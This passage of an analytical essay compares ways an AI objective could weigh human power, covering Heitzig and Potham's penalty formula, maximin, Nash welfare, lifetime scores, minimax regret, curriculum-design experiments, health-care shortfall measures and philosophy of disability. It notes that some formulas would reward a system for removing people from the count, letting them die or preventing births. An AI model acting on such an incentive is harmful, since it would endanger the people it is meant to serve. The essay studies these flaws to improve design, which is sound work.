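The protection is stronger near the bottom. In the 2025 paper, where ξ = 1, no gain to any one other person can make up for someone losing their last bit. In general, even unlimited gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people with 1 bit each cannot make up for that loss. That is three people at ξ = 2 and 1,023 at ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it as a minimal individual right. In a large population, though, the right is weak at ξ = 1, because two people going from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 are enough to outweigh the loss of a third person's last bit.

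### From a smooth rule to maximin

Suppose the lowest score among n people is m. The total penalty is at least 2^(−ξm), from the worst-off person alone, and at most n times that. It follows that

m − (log2 n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m.

As ξ grows, P/ξ therefore approaches the lowest score, which is the value maximin uses. For 1,000 people, the two differ by at most 0.1 bits at ξ = 100. The ranking of any two options also approaches leximin's, because equal penalties cancel and the penalty on the lowest score that differs increasingly outweighs the rest.

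At moderate values of ξ, the formula behaves quite differently from leximin. One example is the earlier case in which A, B, C and D start with 0, 1, 3 and 5 bits and share six units of help.

| A's gain per unit | Units for A under leximin | Units for A under P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 bits | 4.67 | 4 |
| 0.1 bits | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 bits | 6 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

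The last column has no jump. As help becomes less useful to A, the formula at first gives A more of it, then less, and then none once a unit gives A 1/32 of a bit or less. This is because the value of a small gain is proportional to the penalty of the person who gets it. At that point B, C and D have 5 bits each, so each has a penalty of 1/32, compared with A's 1.

The cutoff falls as other people become more powerful. If they had 10 bits each, A would get help for any gain above about a thousandth of a bit per unit, and if they had 20 bits each, the cutoff would be about a millionth of a bit per unit. The priority is always limited, but in a population with a lot of power it may be hard to distinguish from leximin's.

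### When ten people cannot gain anything

Heitzig and Potham's formula can be applied to people whose power cannot be raised, though they do not work through such a case. Suppose there are 1,000 people. Ten have 0 bits whatever the system does, and the other 990 have 10 bits each. The system can either leave things as they are or double the options of all 990, which gives them 11 bits each. Let ξ = 1, and assume only one period and no uncertainty.

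Heitzig and Potham's system picks options at random, favouring those with higher P. If one option's P is higher by d bits, the odds in its favour are 2^(β_r × d) to 1, where the parameter β_r sets how strongly the system favours higher P. Their 2025 simulation used β_r = 5.

| | With the ten | Without the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty at 10 bits | 10.967 | 0.967 |
| Total penalty at 11 bits | 10.483 | 0.483 |
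| Rise in P | 0.065 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds of choosing the better option | 1.25 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, as independence requires, but the system chooses the better option only about 56% of the time with the ten present, compared with 97% without them. Even unlimited power for the 990 would raise P by only 0.13 bits. With ξ = 2, doubling their options raises P by a ten-thousandth of a bit, and the system chooses almost at random.

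How much the preference fades depends on what share of people have power that cannot be raised and on how much power everyone else has. With one person in 10,000 at the floor and the rest at 10 bits, doubling everyone else's options would raise P by 0.87 bits. If the rest had 20 bits, the same doubling would raise P by only 0.007 bits.

Scores can easily be higher than that, since a reliable yes-or-no choice at each of 100 steps came to about 98 bits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If the 990 people had more than about 60 bits each, their combined penalty would be so small that adding it to 10 would give exactly 10. The options would then tie, as they do under maximin, even though the exact formula ranks them.

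A designer could compensate by raising β_r. In the 1,000-person example, a value of about 77 brings the odds back to 32 to 1. But the same system would then act on a 1-bit difference elsewhere with odds of more than 10^23 to 1. Heitzig and Potham limit β_r because their measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and a system that maximized it fully might push those aspects to undesirable levels.

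Another fix is to base the odds on the difference between total penalties instead of their ratio. The ten people's penalties would then cancel. Heitzig and Potham use ratios because a delay multiplies every total penalty by the same factor, and they do not want losses of power to count for less in the system's choices merely because they come later. With two options, the odds can stay the same both when a constant is added to the total penalties, as with the ten people, and when the totals are multiplied by a common factor, as with a delay, only if the odds depend only on which option is better.

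### When one of the ten can gain a little

If the system could help one of the ten after all, a gain of 0.95 bits for that person would reduce the total penalty by as much as doubling the options of all 990 others. The music switch described earlier, worth 1 bit to someone who can use it reliably, would reduce the penalty slightly more.

That is a heavy weight, but many people might accept it, since the person would go from no choices to one, while the others already have about a thousand options each. ξ = 2 is harder to defend. A gain of about 0.0005 bits for that person would then rank equally with doubling the 990 people's options, to which the system would be nearly indifferent. That gain is the channel capacity of two movements that each switch on the right lamp 51.3% of the time instead of 50%.

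### The reward for removing people from the count

Every penalty is positive, so taking anyone off the list raises P. Removing the ten people from the 1,000-person example raises it by 3.5 bits, over 50 times as much as doubling everyone else's options. At β_r = 5, the system would favor removing them over keeping them by more than 180,000 to 1. Dividing the total penalty by the number of people barely helps, because P would still rise by 3.49 bits.

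The system could get this reward by classifying the ten as not human, or by letting them die if its model stops counting people when they die. It would also have a reason to prevent births, because a newborn with 0 bits would lower P by 0.13 bits. Even adding an adult with 10 bits would lower P slightly.

Heitzig and Potham's equations use a fixed set of people, which avoids the problem as long as the system cannot change the set. Who is in the set matters less than whether it is the same for every option. If the ten are left out under every option, their absence does not change how the system ranks options for everyone else, and the system has no incentive to remove them. The problem arises when one action leads to a smaller set than another.

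### Risk and changes over time

The ranking stays the same in the 1,000-person example because it has only one period and no uncertainty. For longer plans, Heitzig and Potham use two more parameters. The parameter η sets how strongly the system avoids uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids risk. If S is the total penalty in a given period, the system tries to minimise the expected value of

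(the discounted sum of S^η over time)^ρ.

The ten people add the same constant to every option. This does not change the ranking when both parameters equal 1, but it can when either is greater than 1.

Suppose η = 2, ρ = 1, and there are two periods with no discounting. The 990 people can have either 10 bits in both periods (the steady plan) or 9.5 in one and 12 in the other (the uneven plan). The system chooses the plan with the smaller sum of the squares of S. Without the ten, the sums are 1.87 for the steady plan and 1.93 for the uneven one, so it chooses the steady plan. With the ten, the sums are 240.5 and 234.1, so it chooses the uneven plan.

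This happens because adding 10 to a small number x before squaring it gives 100 + 20x + x². Only the x² term penalises unevenness, and it is now small beside 20x. The same numbers apply to risk if ρ = 2, η = 1 and the uneven plan is a coin toss between 9.5 and 12 bits in a single period. People whose scores never change can therefore make the system less cautious on everyone else's behalf. The effect would be slight at η = 1.1, the value in the 2025 simulation, because the system would have little extra aversion to unevenness to lose.

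### Multiplying scores

Economists often use Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's scores. It favors the worse-off because raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising one from 10 to 11 adds only 10%. But if one person's score cannot be raised above 0 bits, the product is zero whatever anyone else has, so every option ties.

A known repair is a rule from Caragiannis and colleagues that first maximises the number of people with scores above zero, then the product of those people's scores. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) and *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) both use it. In the six-unit example, when A gains nothing, the rule gives (0, 5, 5, 5), as leximin does.

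But if help raises A's score at all, A must get some so that four people have positive scores. The product is then highest when A gets 3.33 units, however little each unit achieves, because halving A's gain per unit halves the product for every split and so leaves the best split unchanged. At 0.001 bits per unit, A ends up with 0.003 bits, while B and C have 3.33 each instead of 5. The allocation still jumps when A's gain per unit rises above zero, though by less than under leximin. In the 1,000-person example, the rule would rank giving one of the ten a millionth of a bit above doubling everyone else's options.

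Multiplying people's numbers of options instead of their bits would avoid the zeros, since a person with 0 bits still has one option. But multiplying options is equivalent to adding bits, so the worst-off would get no extra weight.

### Whether a moderate weight is possible

A smaller ξ might reduce these problems, but a moderate weight is hard to choose, as Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) show in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*. Suppose that, for any w, you prefer two people each having w units of well-being to one having w − 0.9 and the other w + 1. This seems a mild preference for equality, since it gives up only a tenth of a unit in total. But if you also rank distributions by adding up weighted scores, you must prefer everyone having w to half having w − 8 and the other half having any amount, however large.

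A consistent preference at small stakes makes the value of further units shrink very quickly. If you would refuse to let one person lose 0.5 so that another could gain 1, each unit must be worth less than half as much as the one before. All the units above any given level are then together worth less than twice the first of them, so even an unlimited gain has a limited value. Nebel and Stefánsson say their results also apply to goods other than well-being, including measures of capability.

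Heitzig and Potham's formula has this feature at every level of power. Suppose 1,000 people have 10 bits each and ξ = 1. If half of them fall to 9 bits, their penalties double, and those 500 people alone now have the same total penalty as all 1,000 did before. No gain to the other half can make up for that. In general, if everyone starts with equal power, the formula rules out any change that takes 1/ξ bits from half of them, however much the others would gain. This restriction is plausible when people would lose their last choice, but much less so when they would go from 100 bits to 99. Delay invariance requires the formula to treat the two cases alike.

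Nebel and Stefánsson argue that if we can't trust our intuitions about numbers of units, we have no basis for choosing any particular weight. There is also less reason to distrust these intuitions for power than for well-being, because power is measured in bits, which have a fixed meaning.

Weighting people by rank, with more weight for the second-worst-off than the third-worst-off and so on, avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, you would refuse the same trade of 0.9 for 1 in at least one case. You must then prefer everyone having w to half of them having w − 2 and the other half having about w + 10^229.

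Nebel and Stefánsson hope someone will find a better theory but are not optimistic. They think that anyone who accepts the extreme results might as well accept leximin, and that anyone who gives up the mild preference for equality is close to simply adding up the scores.

A different curve can still make the problem less severe. The table compares three values of ξ against a penalty of 1/(1 + I), chosen only for illustration because it shrinks more slowly as power grows. The first two rows use the 1,000-person example.

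| | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | Penalty 1/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in P from doubling the 990 people's options, as a share of the rise without the ten | 98% | 6.5% | 0.005% | 90% |
| Gain to one of the ten that counts as much as that doubling | No gain is enough | 0.95 bits | 0.0005 bits | No gain is enough |
| Loss to half of a population at 10 bits that no gain to the other half can offset | 10 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 5.5 bits |
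| Number of people at 1 bit whose unlimited gains cannot offset another's last bit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Lowering ξ to 0.1 nearly removes the fading, but it also removes the protection for a person's last bit. The fading would return if ordinary people had about 100 bits, because the penalties depend only on ξ multiplied by I. The slower curve protects the last bit as strongly as ξ = 1 does, and keeps about half of the preference even if the 990 people have 98 bits each. It does not fully avoid Nebel and Stefánsson's dilemma. If everyone had 100 bits, it would rule out any change that lowered half of them to 49 bits, however much the others gained.

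The slower curve also requires scores above −1, which the 2026 measure guarantees but the 2025 one doesn't. It violates delay invariance too, because it ranks (1, 9) above (1.8, 2.8) but reverses the order if a delay lowers every score by 0.9 bits. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, that delay would be about 31 steps. This seems a minor drawback for a rule that protects a person's last choice without letting people whose power can't be raised outweigh everyone else.

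## Comparing lifetimes, or shortfalls from what each person could attain

Every rule so far has compared how much power people have at one moment. A designer could keep any of these rules but compare each person's power over a lifetime, or the gap between the power each person has and the power they could have. Comparing lifetimes helps with newborns, but not with people who will never gain power. If the rule compares gaps, someone whose power can't be raised no longer gets priority, but the AI may also neglect people who are merely hard to help.

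### Whole lives or single moments

Thomas Nagel argued in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) that equality is about people's prospects over their whole lives, not what they have at a particular time. Part of the appeal is that a later gain can make up for an earlier loss to the same person, but not for a loss to someone else. On this view, having no power as a newborn is not much of a disadvantage if the rest of the life goes well. A woman who dies at 85 after six decades of wide choices isn't among the worst off, even in her last hours, but a child who dies at eight is.

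Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined an unequal society in which the people at the top and bottom change places partway through their lives. Their lives are equally good as wholes, but at any given time some people live far better than others, and McKerlie thought an egalitarian could still object to that. The objection seems stronger for power than for income, because someone who is powerless today is at the mercy of other people today, however much power that person will have in twenty years.

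Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), also considered comparing the same stage of different lives, such as one person's childhood with another's. He thought all of these views had some merit. If people were compared only with others of the same age, newborns would no longer rank at the bottom, since no newborn can do much. A 40-year-old with a profound intellectual disability would still rank there, because most 40-year-olds can do a great deal.

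### Combining each person's years first

Heitzig and Potham's main formula compares people moment by moment, because it combines their scores into P before combining anything over time. P doesn't depend on who has which score, and an axiom they call "Momentism" makes the result over time depend only on the sequence of values of P. The formula therefore gives the same result whether the same person is always at the bottom or people take turns there.

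An appendix to their 2026 paper sets out the opposite order. Each person first gets a lifetime score:

lifetime score = −log2 of the expected value of (the discounted sum of 2^(−ηI) over time)^ρ

The system then combines these scores across people:

−log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × lifetime score)

If η, ρ and ξ all equal 1 and everyone has the same discount, the order makes no difference, because the system adds up the same penalties either way. At other values, the order can matter a lot. Suppose two people live through two periods without discounting, with ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1. The table gives the total penalty under each order, where lower is better.

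| Plan | Combining people first | Combining each person's time first |
|---|---|---|
| One person always has 0 bits, the other always 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| They take turns at 0 and 10 bits | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both always have 1 bit | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Combining people first ranks the first two plans equally, which a defender of comparing whole lives would find wrong. Combining each person's time first strongly favours taking turns over a fixed hierarchy. But, as McKerlie complains, it barely distinguishes taking turns from a plan in which nobody is ever powerless.

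Heitzig and Potham give mostly practical reasons for combining power across people at each moment before combining it over time. This order produces a figure for everyone's present power, which helps in comparing generations, or humanity with AI systems. Developers could use that figure as a training reward, or as part of a limit on what a system may do while assisting a particular user. Economists who study growth and climate also tend to combine across people first, although philosophers of welfare more often combine over each person's lifetime first. None of these points is a moral argument for comparing people's power at each moment rather than over their lifetimes.

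### How death changes who is worst off

Suppose an infant will have 5 years at 0 bits and then 70 years at 10 bits, a dying person has one year left at 0 bits, and an adult has 70 years left at 10 bits. Let each year count for 3% less than the one before, with η = ρ = 1. The infant's penalties add up to 4.73, almost all of it from the first five years, which gives a lifetime score of −log2 4.73, or −2.2 bits. The dying person's penalty is 1, for a score of 0 bits, and the adult's penalties add up to 0.029, for a score of 5.1 bits.

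These figures leave out the years after death. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Years after death | Infant | Dying person | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | −2.2 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Count as 0 bits, without end | −3.0 | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| Count as 5.65 bits, without end | −2.3 | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| Left out, using the average penalty per year lived | 2.7 | 0 | 10 |

The infant is worst off in the first and third rows, and the dying person is worst off in the other two. The first row gives the system a reason to let people die, just as it had when deaths shortened the list of people. If the adult died after one year, their score would rise from 5.1 to 10 bits. Counting the years after death as 0 bits removes that reason, because the same early death would then lower the adult's score from −2.0 to −5.0.

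The third row uses the score that the 2026 measure can give a dead person who is still counted in the population, if the world is long-lasting and fully predictable. Averaging over the years lived, as in the last row, stops a long life from counting against someone. But it also gives the system a reason to let people die before a period of low power that would lower their average.

The appendix suggests that the weight on a person's future could reflect their life expectancy. This would distort the comparison again, because people with short life expectancies would look better off than others who had the same power at every moment. For example, someone with a constant 10 bits scores 4.9 if each year counts for 97% as much as the one before, but 9 if it counts for only half as much.

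Lifetime power, as the appendix defines it, also covers only future years. A child and an 85-year-old who each have one year left at 0 bits get the same score, although the child has had far less. Nagel's view would require the system to keep a record of what each person had been able to do.

### Years that cannot be improved

The infant's first five years also dominate the lifetime score, just as ten people at zero dominated the total penalty of a thousand people. Raising the infant's power from 10 bits to 20 in all 70 later years, from about a thousand options to about a million, would add less than 0.01 bits to the lifetime score. One extra bit in the first year would add 0.16. If the infant were worst off, a system that applied maximin to these scores would therefore put a small gain in infancy, such as from a mobile above the cot, ahead of the child's entire education.

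Adding up the bits avoids this. With the same discount, the infant has a total of 252, the dying person 0, and the adult 294. A better education now counts for much more than the mobile, and it makes no difference whether years after death count as 0 bits or are left out. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that favours steady power, though their axioms also permit a plain sum over time. Under the plain sum, enough extra choices later could make up for ten years with no choices at all. That seems acceptable if it means infancy is handled correctly, though a designer could add a separate safeguard against long periods of powerlessness.

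No version of the lifetime score helps with someone who will never have any power. If years after death count as 0 bits, a person who stays unconscious until they die scores −5.1, whether they live for one more year or forty. The plain sum gives them 0. Assuming nobody's power goes below 0 bits, each is the lowest score its formula allows, so maximin again ties every option. Comparing lifetimes therefore means fewer people cause the problem, but it doesn't remove it.

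### Comparing what people have with what they could have had

Regret is the gap between what a person gets and the most the available actions could have given them. Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Savage was thinking of one decision-maker facing several possible states of the world, but the rule works the same way across several people.

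In the earlier example, A, B, C and D start with 0, 1, 3 and 5 bits and share six units of help. If one person got all six units, B could reach 7 bits, C 9 and D 11. A person's regret is how far they end up below the most they could reach. When help does nothing for A, A's regret is zero under every option, so A doesn't affect the choice. Minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible by giving B, C and D two units each, which leaves each of them 4 bits short. The final scores are (0, 3, 5, 7), compared with (0, 5, 5, 5) under leximin. D gets as much help as B because minimax regret doesn't take into account who started lowest.

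Another possibility is to apply maximin to the proportion of each person's maximum that they attain. If A can gain nothing, A's proportion is 0/0, which is undefined. If A gains 0.001 bits per unit, A could reach 0.006 bits, and the rule gives A 2.7 units. Everyone then attains about 45% of their maximum, so A has about 0.003 bits.

| A's gain per unit | Units for A, B, C and D under minimax regret | Units for A, B, C and D under maximin on proportions |
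|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.7, 2.2, 1.1, 0 |
| 0.5 bits | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2.7, 2.2, 1.1, 0 |
| 0.001 bits | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2.7, 2.2, 1.1, 0 |
| Nothing | 0, 2, 2, 2 | undefined |

Minimax regret has no jump at zero, but it can leave the least powerful person without help, as the row for 0.5 bits shows. A has no power and could have had 3 bits, but gets nothing because the others each remain 4 bits short. A gets help only if each unit gives A more than two-thirds of a bit. This is hard to reconcile with priority for the least powerful, since people with severe impairments often have the least power and need the most resources to help.

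The proportional rule fails in the opposite way. It gives A 2.7 units however little A gains from them, as long as the gain is above zero. At zero the rule is undefined. A designer could fix that by leaving A out, but then A's share would drop abruptly from 2.7 units to none when the gain reached zero.

Minimax regret can also favour people who already have the most. Suppose the system could instead spend all six units on a machine that gives D another 15 bits. D's maximum is now 20 bits, so any allocation without the machine leaves D at least 9 bits short. Choosing the machine leaves B and C each only 6 bits short. A system following minimax regret therefore chooses it, and the final scores are (0, 1, 3, 20).

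The choice between gaps and proportions also depends on the unit. Being 4 bits short means having one-sixteenth of the options one could have had. Minimax regret in bits is therefore the same as maximin on the proportion of attainable options. When A can't gain, A's proportion of options is 1/1, so it is no longer undefined.

### Impossible mazes

Machine-learning researchers have met a similar problem when training systems on the cases those systems handle worst. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had a program build small mazes for an agent by placing the walls, goal and starting point. When they rewarded the program for the agent's failures, it learned to put the goal where the agent could not reach it, and the agent learned little from such mazes.

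Their solution, called PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the program for the gap between the two agents' results. Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the program gets no reward for creating one. The researchers then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved one of these in 40% of trials and another in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained on the worst cases. There were 50 trials per maze, from five training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

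However, the gap's accuracy depends on the second agent's skill. A solvable maze also scores zero if neither agent can solve it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) makes this an explicit rule, giving a score of zero to any training level the agent has never solved, because checking whether a complex level has a solution is often impractical. This is a sensible shortcut for mazes, but applied to people it would ignore anyone who had never been given a switch.

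### When regret cannot fall

Regret can also be impossible to reduce. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right with no clue to where the goal is. It gains 1 point for the right choice and loses 1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, and its average regret is 1 point. Its regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9 points. A program that picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing T-shaped ones, and the agent will get almost no practice in the mazes it could learn to solve.

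In another experiment, an agent had to find the one correct lever out of 64. The correct lever was visible in some rounds and hidden in others, where the rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Training that aimed at high regret used the hidden rounds almost exclusively. The agent ended up guessing, which is the best policy in those rounds and succeeds about 1.5% of the time, but it also failed when the correct lever was visible.

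ReMiDi, the alternative proposed by Beukman and colleagues, starts with the cases where regret is highest, holds the agent's behaviour fixed there, and moves on to cases that the agent can tell apart from them. Leximin similarly freezes the worst-off and then helps everyone else. ReMiDi's agent did as well as the one from ordinary regret training when the lever was hidden, and it found the lever every time it was visible. When Beukman and colleagues trained four simulated robots to walk, ReMiDi scored 193 to 344 points, depending on the robot, while ordinary regret training scored −50 to 126. They designed these experiments to produce the problem, and say it had not been a major obstacle in many earlier tests.

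The same thing could happen with people. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions that doctors can't distinguish. The right drug would give the patient 10 bits of power, and the wrong one none. Choosing a drug at random leaves an average regret of 5 bits whichever condition the patient has, and no other policy guarantees less. If nobody else's regret can exceed 5 bits, all ways of treating everyone else tie under minimax regret. So using regret solves the problem of people who can't gain power, but the same problem arises with people whose needs the system can't identify.

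Some later work replaces regret with a score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. The score is zero for tasks the agent always or never completes, and highest for tasks it completes half the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods that used the two scores. Learnability worked better in one of the harder environments. In a simpler one, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly, regret gave much better results on the hardest mazes that still had a solution. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose training levels.

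Learnability would be a poor guide to whom a system should help. A system that used it would favour someone who operates a switch correctly half the time over someone who succeeds one time in ten, and would ignore anyone who had never succeeded.

### Text that no model can predict well

The same difficulty arises with language models, because some text is unpredictable by nature. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to train a model that would predict restaurant reviews well even if most of its training text was news. Errors were measured by perplexity (lower is better). A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43.

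Giving extra weight to the topics with the largest errors did not solve this. News was harder to predict than reviews, so training concentrated on news even when the model could hardly improve there. Oren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the lowest error that any model could achieve on each topic. With this correction, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the mixture. When they let any set of sentences count as the worst group, instead of grouping sentences by topic, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst group could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

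They used a very simple model to estimate the lowest achievable errors, and noted that this works as long as the estimates are off by the same amount for every topic. The same is true of minimax regret. Overestimating everyone's maximum by one bit doesn't change which option it picks, but underestimating only A's makes A's gap look smaller than it is. A measurement floor could cause such an underestimate.

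*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to larger models. It first trained a small reference model, then gave more weight to kinds of text on which a second small model did worse than the reference. It used the resulting weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the small ones had. The larger model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the standard mixture of text, and it needed 75,000 training steps to match what the standard mixture achieved in 200,000. Its predictions improved on all 22 kinds of text, including those it saw less of. But a larger reference model led to quite different weights, so there may be several good mixtures. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tests a new way of adjusting such weights on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but describes the experiments as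 preliminary.

A reference model shows what a similar system has achieved, not the most any system could achieve. The human equivalent would be to compare a person with others who have the same diagnosis. If none of them had ever had a microswitch, the comparison would show no shortfall, and the objective would give the AI no reason to provide a microswitch.

These experiments are good evidence that an objective focused on the worst case can waste effort where nothing will improve, and that subtracting an attainable baseline often helps. But they don't show that treating people this way is fair. An agent that stops practising in an impossible maze wrongs nobody, but a person whom a system stops trying to help may have a complaint, especially if the system misjudged what that person could attain.

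### Absolute and proportional shortfall in health care

Health services have long had to decide how to compare a large loss of health with the loss of nearly all the health someone has left. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs a patient will lose to an illness under current treatment. The proportional shortfall is that number divided by the QALYs the patient could have expected without the illness.

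Suppose a child could expect 70 QALYs but will live those 70 years at half of full health. The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 50%. A person of 80 could expect 8 QALYs but will die after only 0.2. Their absolute shortfall is 7.8 QALYs and their proportional shortfall is 97.5%. The child's case is more severe by the absolute measure but less severe by the proportional one.

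The Netherlands uses the proportional measure. In 2015, its health care institute set out cost limits for treatments of €20,000 per QALY for the least severe conditions, €50,000 for shortfalls of about 40% to 70%, and €80,000 above that. Norway adopted the absolute measure in 2016, after a working group under Jon Magnussen proposed six bands, with the highest limit for shortfalls of 20 QALYs or more. England has used both since 2022. Its health technology body, NICE, multiplies the benefit of a treatment by 1.2 if the shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or 85%, and by 1.7 if it is at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

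| | Child losing half of 70 QALYs | Person of 80 losing 7.8 of 8 QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Middle limit, €50,000 per QALY | Highest limit, €80,000 per QALY |
| Norway (2015 proposal) | Highest of six bands | Second-lowest band |
| England | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The child gets a weight of only 1.2 in England because NICE discounts future years by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss from 35 QALYs to about 13.

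These shortfalls compare patients with people who don't have the illness, whether or not any treatment could close the gap, so none of them is a regret. A patient with an untreatable condition can have a very large shortfall and no regret. Such patients don't paralyse the health service, because extra weight for severity, as in the Norwegian case earlier, cannot justify a treatment that achieves nothing.

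Suppose a system shared the six units of help so as to maximize the sum of everyone's gains in bits, with A's gains multiplied by 1.7. A would get help only if each unit gave A more than about 0.59 bits. That threshold is slightly lower than the two-thirds of a bit required under minimax regret, but far higher than the 1/32 of a bit required under Heitzig and Potham's formula at ξ = 1.

To measure shortfalls in power, a designer would also have to choose a baseline. If the baseline is the power of other people the same age, newborns have almost no shortfall, while a 40-year-old with a profound intellectual disability has a very large one. If the baseline is the most power a person could attain with available help, the 40-year-old's shortfall may be small, and it gets smaller as the system's estimate of what they could attain gets lower. The same-age baseline is safer because the shortfall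 stays large even when the system underestimates what someone could learn to do. But that baseline only keeps the weight on their gains high, and the system must still look for help that works.

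## Leaving people out of the comparison, or counting power exercised through others

However a system measures shortfalls, it will be unable to raise some people's power. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what justice requires for people with the most severe disabilities. Some leave them out of the main comparison and provide for them separately. Others include everyone and let guardians or carers use opportunities on a person's behalf.

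### Resources and what people can do with them

Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as rights, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. In a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?", Amartya Sen objected that people with equal resources may have very unequal opportunities. Someone who cannot walk may have the same income as a neighbour and still be unable to get to work. A rule that maximises total satisfaction can leave this person even worse off, because extra money should go to the neighbour if the neighbour would enjoy it more. Comparing levels of satisfaction is unreliable too, since a cheerful person may be content with very little.

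Sen proposed comparing capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something of value, such as moving about, being well nourished or taking part in community life. Human power is similar, but it counts any goal, valuable or not.

Comparing people by what they can do, instead of by income, creates the problem of people who cannot be raised. A government can always raise someone's income by sending them money, but no amount of money would enable some people to do as much as others can.

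### Postponing the question, or doubting the claim

Rawls avoided the problem by assuming that all citizens can take part in social cooperation over a complete life. He called this a simplification and hoped to extend the theory to harder cases later. He thought it obvious that we have duties towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities. But *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (Stark 2007) points out that he did not say whether these are duties of justice.

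On Stark's reading, the assumption leaves out fewer people than it might seem to. It covers children, including newborns, because they will cooperate later, and most elderly and dying people because they already have. Someone in a wheelchair who is kept out of work only by stairs also counts as able to cooperate. The assumption leaves out adults who could not take part even if their society tried hard to accommodate them with its current technology.

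In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, the philosopher McMahan questions whether some people with cognitive impairments have any claim to special compensation. He considers people impaired since conception or soon after, who lack self-consciousness and barely respond to their surroundings or to other people. He says none of his claims applies to mild or moderate impairments.

One argument for compensation is that these people are very badly off. McMahan replies that a low level of well-being is different from misfortune. A healthy dog can't enjoy most of what makes a human life good, but we don't think it is unfortunate or that justice requires compensating it. To say that a person with similar mental capacities is unfortunate, we need some standard that the person falls short of and the dog does not.

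McMahan prefers to judge how unfortunate individuals are by comparing them with the highest capacities they have had or were born with the potential to develop. He rejects the more obvious standard, what is normal for the species, using an imaginary chimpanzee that scientists engineer to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. If brain damage then reduced it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, it would have suffered a terrible misfortune, although it would still be normal for its species. By McMahan's standard, a brilliant philosopher who has a devastating stroke is very unfortunate, and so is a baby who loses the potential for normal development through an injury, but someone who never had that potential is not.

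Another argument is that these people are worse off than almost everyone else. McMahan accepts that justice might require narrowing the gap even if it can't be closed. But theories of justice that exclude animals usually do so because animals lack certain psychological capacities, and he argues that the same test would exclude humans who lack them.

McMahan's standard resembles measuring how far a person falls short of what they could have attained, and it has similar weaknesses. He admits he cannot answer every objection to it. Two babies might have the same abilities and prospects, yet only the one whose condition came from an injury would count as unfortunate. It is also unclear what counts as potential. If eye transplants were routine, we would say some people born blind had the potential to see. By the same reasoning, a treatment that enlarged the brain might give someone potential they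 now seem to lack.

Even if McMahan is right, his conclusion covers very few people. It would not apply to the participants in the microswitch studies, who were responsive enough to learn to touch objects for music. In his view, beneficence still requires us to consider the interests of people with the most severe impairments, and we have further reasons to respect their families' commitment to them. But he thinks some constraints on how we treat people with such impairments may be weaker than people have traditionally supposed, and many readers will reject that.

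### The same threshold for everyone

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes nearly the opposite approach. Her list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, play, relationships with others and control over one's environment. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she argues that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of these capabilities, and that people who need more help to reach it should get more. The goal is the same for people with cognitive disabilities, though a surrogate may have to use some of the opportunities for them, and might even vote on behalf of someone who cannot make a choice.

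In her 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum asks society to bring each person as close to the threshold as possible, with guardianship for those who cannot decide alone. To have equal political entitlements under her theory, a person must have human parents and be capable of some kind of active striving. This excludes very few people, such as those in a permanent vegetative state and those with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. A wrong diagnosis could exclude someone who should be included, because some patients who seem unresponsive can follow commands mentally.

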